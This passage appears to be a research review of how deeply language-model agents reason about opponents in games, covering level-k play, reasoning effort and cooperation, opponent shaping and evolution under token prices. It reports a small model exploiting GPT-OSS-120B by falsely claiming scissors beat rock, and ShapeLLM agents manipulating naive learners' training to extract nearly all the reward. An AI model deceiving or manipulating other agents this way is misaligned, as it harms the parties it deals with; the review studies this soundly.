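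The models did worse when they had to work out the opponent's level from 30 of its past moves. Even with the least noisy histories, accuracy was 55% to 66% in the ring game, 10% to 18% in an auction where the loser also pays, and below 3% in a bargaining game. It stayed above 80% only in the request game. In Xie and colleagues' hide-and-seek tests, GPT-5.4 also calculated well with a correct description of its opponent and poorly without one.

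One apparent failure in the request game may have been good play. A level-9 opponent should ask for 52, so the level-10 reply is 50. The models identified this opponent almost perfectly, yet in 64 of 80 trials they asked for 70, the level-0 choice. But the opponents' past moves were noisy. By Zhang and Sarkar's formula, a level-9 opponent asks for 52 only about 76% of the time, so asking for 50 earns about 50 + 0.76 × 24 ≈ 68 on average, while asking for 70 always earns 70.

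### Larger models and longer reasoning

Studies of standard guessing games also find that capable models reason further than people. Zhang and Sarkar cite work by Kader and Lee that places reasoning-tuned models near level 3 and humans below level 2. Teo's *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) cites a study of the game in which players guess two thirds of the average. Leading models named about 18 on average, while people named about 37. On the scale that starts at 50, 18 lies between levels 2 and 3. In a group of people who average 37, the winning number is about 25, so the models reasoned further than was most profitable, much like the deepest-reasoning students in Alaoui and Penta's experiment.

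Some methods cannot detect deep reasoning. *CHBench* (2025) describes a model's choices as a mixture of reasoning levels 0 to 3, so it would misclassify a model that reasons to level 6.

A larger model uses more computation per token, so using a larger model is one way to give an agent more thinking. Teo compared Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and concludes in a working draft that size determines a model's level, which then stays fixed. In one game, four players each decide over ten rounds how many of 20 tokens to put into a shared pot, and every token in the pot pays each player 0.4. People contribute about half at first, then gradually less. The Qwen models' contributions stayed flat or rose at every size, and they did not drop in the last round, even though it was announced. Teo infers that the models recall a level suited to the type of game instead of working one out.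 However, the opening contribution did not change measurably with size. The models in a larger benchmark that Teo cites did defect in the last round, so the failure to reason backward from the last round may be specific to Qwen 2.5.

*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) argues that a reasoning model's compute budget, the length of text it can process, and its training data limit the level of strategic reasoning it can reach. If so, the gap between the model's play and full strategic reasoning should shrink as its compute budget grows. To test this, researchers would need to run one model at several budgets.

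The clearest results of this kind come from the tic-tac-toe games in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026), where two OpenAI models played a perfect opponent at three settings of reasoning effort. The last column of the table shows the extra tokens used per percentage point gained over the next lower setting.

| Model | Effort | Optimal moves | Tokens per move | Extra tokens per point gained |
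|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | Low | 73.1% | 1,055 | |
| GPT-5 nano | Medium | 84.3% | 3,527 | 221 |
| GPT-5 nano | High | 88.0% | 7,248 | 1,006 |
| GPT-5 mini | Low | 75.8% | 351 | |
| GPT-5 mini | Medium | 88.7% | 763 | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini | High | 92.2% | 1,899 | 325 |

Going from medium to high effort takes about 5 times as many tokens per percentage point gained as going from low to medium for GPT-5 nano, and about 10 times as many for GPT-5 mini. The gain from medium to high is also small enough that it could be chance. The cost view assumes diminishing returns like these, and after a tenfold price cut, going from medium to high would cost about as much per point as going from low to medium does now. But tic-tac-toe against a perfect opponent requires looking ahead, not guessing about the other player. Hide-and-seek depends entirely on such guessing, and there Xie and colleagues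 found no gain from higher effort.

Games with more players are harder to study because they take longer. In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (2026), GPT-5.1 agents played Avalon, a game of hidden roles. Raising their effort from low to high lengthened the average decision from 7.5 to 107 seconds. Only 18 of the 188 games varied effort, too few to detect anything but a very large effect.

No published study appears to measure one model's level at several token budgets in games like Zhang and Sarkar's. It is therefore unknown whether longer reasoning raises a model's level or helps it choose the level that suits its opponent.

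### When an extra level hurts coordination

Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, tested agents of orders 0, 1 and 2. These orders count predictions about a partner's next action, as in the level-k model, not predictions about how the partner learns. In one task, two agents repeatedly choose A or B and get 5 points each when their choices differ and nothing when they match.

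Pairs whose orders differed by one got the maximum of 75 points. When agents could see only the previous round, every other pairing got 0. An order-2 agent with an order-0 partner therefore got 0, while an order-1 agent would have got 75. In a cooking game, pairs one order apart finished in 44 to 51 steps, while the others averaged 84 or more.

These scores let us predict how such a population would change if agents lost points for computation. Suppose agents meet at random and a share $p_1$ of them is at order 1. Before any deduction, agents of orders 0 and 2 both earn $75p_1$, because both coordinate only with order 1, and an order-1 agent earns $75(1-p_1)$. If order-2 agents lose any more points than order-0 agents, order 0 drives them out. If order-1 agents lose $c$ more points per game than order-0 agents, their share settles at $\tfrac12-c/150$, which is 40% when $c$ is 15 and 49% when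 $c$ is 1.5. Reducing the deduction therefore raises the share of agents at order 1, but order 2 still disappears.

Mu and colleagues also built an agent that runs orders 0, 1 and 2 side by side and acts on the prediction from whichever order has been most accurate about its partner. It coordinated well with different kinds of partner. The agent uses its extra computation to choose among these orders rather than to go beyond order 2.

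### Longer reasoning and cooperation

In social dilemmas, longer reasoning has often reduced cooperation. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) varied the number of reasoning steps that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, took before playing a one-round public goods game with four players. With no reasoning steps, the model cooperated in 96% of 100 trials. With five or six steps, cooperation fell by about 60%, and it did not recover with more steps, standing at 33% with 15. Asking the model to reflect on its answer reduced cooperation by a similar amount, 57.7%.

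Teo's public goods game can illustrate how such a change affects earnings. An agent that keeps its 20 tokens always earns 12 more than one that gives them all, because 20 tokens in the pot return only 8 to the giver. If everyone gives all 20 tokens with probability 0.96, the average player earns 31.5, and at 0.33 the average falls to 24.0. A single agent gains by reasoning its way to keeping its tokens, but a population of such agents ends up poorer. Extra reasoning also stops raising an agent's earnings after a few steps, since an agent that already contributes nothing cannot contribute less.

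*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found the same loss in public goods games where agents could join an institution that punishes free-riders. Traditional models contributed more, joined the institution more often and earned higher total payoffs than reasoning models. But the two kinds of model differ in more than how long they think, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the GPT-4o test about the effect of thinking length.

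Newer reasoning models seem to respond more to what their partner does. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) compared models with and without reasoning. For the reasoning versions of Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2, the partner's strategy accounted for about 84% of the variation in cooperation not explained by other factors, and the emotions a partner displayed had no measurable effect. The partner's strategy had less effect on the models without reasoning. In a harmony game, where cooperating is best whatever the partner does, the reasoning models always cooperated, while the others did not fully understand the game. So reasoning can also correct a mistake that lowers cooperation, though the harmony test used only one run per model and condition.

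Low reasoning effort may make an agent easier to fool. In Piche and colleagues' coin-dividing game, rock-paper-scissors hands determine which player values the coins more. The small model that learned to exploit GPT-OSS-120B sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get more coins, and GPT-OSS-120B, running at low effort, accepted. Checking such a claim takes one step of ordinary reasoning. More effort might well have protected the larger model without making it model the other agent more deeply.

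### Shaping another language model's learning

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* tests learning awareness more directly. Its shaping method, ShapeLLM, adapts M-FOS and Shaper to language models. Both agents are copies of Gemma 2, a small open model with 2 billion parameters, and each produces a single token per move, such as C or D, without writing any reasoning.

In each training trial, the two agents play five episodes of 20 rounds each, in five parallel games. One agent is a naive learner that sees only the last round's moves and updates its parameters after every episode. The other, the shaper, also sees a running count of how often each outcome has occurred in the trial, and it updates only when the trial is over. As in M-FOS, the shaper is trained to maximize its total reward over the whole trial.

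The table gives average rewards per step after training, with the usual label for each game. When two naive learners played chicken, each run ended with one player getting 3 and the other 1, so the average is 2.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Its naive opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |

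In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 1 if both defect and about 3 if both cooperate, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets about 4. The shaper therefore got nearly the highest reward possible in every game. Early in training it sharply reduced how often it cooperated, then held that rate steady for a while to keep the opponent cooperating, and finally reduced it further.

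The paper also reports on shapers trained against opponents that initially cooperated about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time, with corresponding differences in the other games. The shapers averaged 3.97 in the prisoner's dilemma, 0.98 in matching pennies and 2.98 in chicken, and the opponent's starting point changed the result by no more than 0.05. A naive learner that received a summary of the episode so far but still updated after every episode did not learn to exploit its opponent, so the extra information alone does not explain the shapers' results.

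The naive learners would have lost less by following a simple fixed rule. Always defecting earns at least 1 per round in this prisoner's dilemma, and choosing heads or tails at random earns 0 on average in matching pennies. The naive learners earned far less than this in both games. High rewards against such opponents show that shaping works on language models, but they are little evidence of how well it would work against opponents that also shape.

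The same method can increase cooperation. In the stag hunt, two players do best by hunting a stag together, but each can hunt a hare alone. Two naive learners usually settled for hares and got an average payoff of 1.30. With one shaper, both got 3.96. In a prisoner's dilemma where the shaper received a bonus for mutual cooperation, its naive opponent got 2.86 instead of 1.

By the invasion test, a shaper would spread quickly among naive learners, because it gets 3.96 against them while they get 1.00 with each other. Whether it would persist depends on what two shapers get with each other, which the paper did not measure. The calculation also assumes that a shaper can handle learners it did not train against.

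Published experiments do not appear to include a language-model agent of order 2 or above in learning awareness. Piche and colleagues consider even LOLA impractical for language models, because its computation grows with the square of the number of parameters. Software can avoid calculating the full matrix of second derivatives, but the sampling noise would remain. ShapeLLM's method could also produce a deeper agent, without higher derivatives, by training it against shapers instead of naive learners. In ShapeLLM, a naive learner updates after 100 rounds of play (five parallel games of 20 rounds), and a shaper after 500. An agent that had to observe five of the shaper's updates would update after 2,500 rounds, and each further order would again multiply the rounds per update by five.

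### Evolution under a token price

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment that comes closest to evolving agents under a compute budget. Twenty copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, differing only in their written instructions, solved arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. Each agent started with 1,000 units and earned 100 for every correct answer. Whenever an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it and received a reworded copy of the instructions of one of the five most profitable agents. One market deducted 500 units for each wrong answer and nothing for tokens. Another charged 1 unit per output token and nothing for errors. In a control condition, the researchers replaced two random agents per round. The agents did not know the rules and received no feedback.

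| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction for errors | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Random replacement | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

Selection on token use alone thus destroyed accuracy, because agents that wrote less also calculated worse. The outcome would probably differ if the market rewarded accuracy as well as low token use. With both rules in force and a price of one unit per token, an agent with 94% accuracy and 443 tokens would get 70 − 443 = −373 per round, and one with 10% accuracy and 160 tokens would get −350 − 160 = −510. The accurate agent loses less at any token price below about 1.5 units, and the inaccurate agent loses less above it. A price cut would therefore lengthen agents' reasoning only if it crossed such a threshold.

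The study's tasks involve no opponent, and it tests only one token price above zero, so it cannot show whether cheaper tokens lead agents to model others more deeply. No published experiment seems to combine strategic play, selection and several token prices.

### An experiment that would fill the gap

Such an experiment could use a single model with public weights, so that all agents have the same abilities and researchers can retrain them. The starting population would contain naive learners, shapers trained against naive learners, and agents trained against those shapers, which would stand in for order 2. Each type would come in versions with low, medium and high reasoning effort, to separate the computation used for thinking during play from the computation used for training.

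The agents would meet at random and play repeated games, with their parameters still changing during the encounter. After each generation, the types with the highest net payoff would get more copies. Net payoff would be the game payoff minus the cost of the tokens used and each encounter's share of the training cost. *Lark* (2025), an evolutionary method for language-model agents, already includes token use in selection, but it lowers a strategy's score only when the strategy exceeds a target length. Charging for every token would also reward savings below that target.

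Separate populations would lose points at different rates, for example 0.001, 0.0001, 0.00001 and 0 points per token. If a high-effort move takes 1,900 tokens, as it did for GPT-5 mini in tic-tac-toe, an agent would lose 1.9 points per move at the highest rate, about as much as the gap between mutual cooperation and mutual defection in ShapeLLM's prisoner's dilemma. At the next two rates, it would lose 0.19 and 0.019 points.

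The population with free tokens matters most. If agents trained against shapers spread as the token price falls and dominate when tokens are free, that would strongly support the view that the cost of computation limits depth. If shapers take over at a moderate price and no deeper type spreads even when tokens are free, extra depth has stopped helping. Another set of populations could have free tokens but a limited number of training games, to test whether the number of games limits depth instead. Testing the winners against agents from a different model family would show whether their skill depends on familiar opponents.

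The experiment would need both the prisoner's dilemma and a contest such as matching pennies, because deeper learning awareness may keep helping agents in one but not the other. It would also need a control with random replacement, since rewording instructions without any selection raised accuracy from 38% to 67% in the arithmetic market, though with ten runs that rise could be chance. Researchers would have to measure learning awareness directly, by checking whether an agent changes what a standard naive learner and a standard shaper learn. Token counts alone would not be enough, because an agent can write thousands of tokens about a game without considering how its opponent learns.
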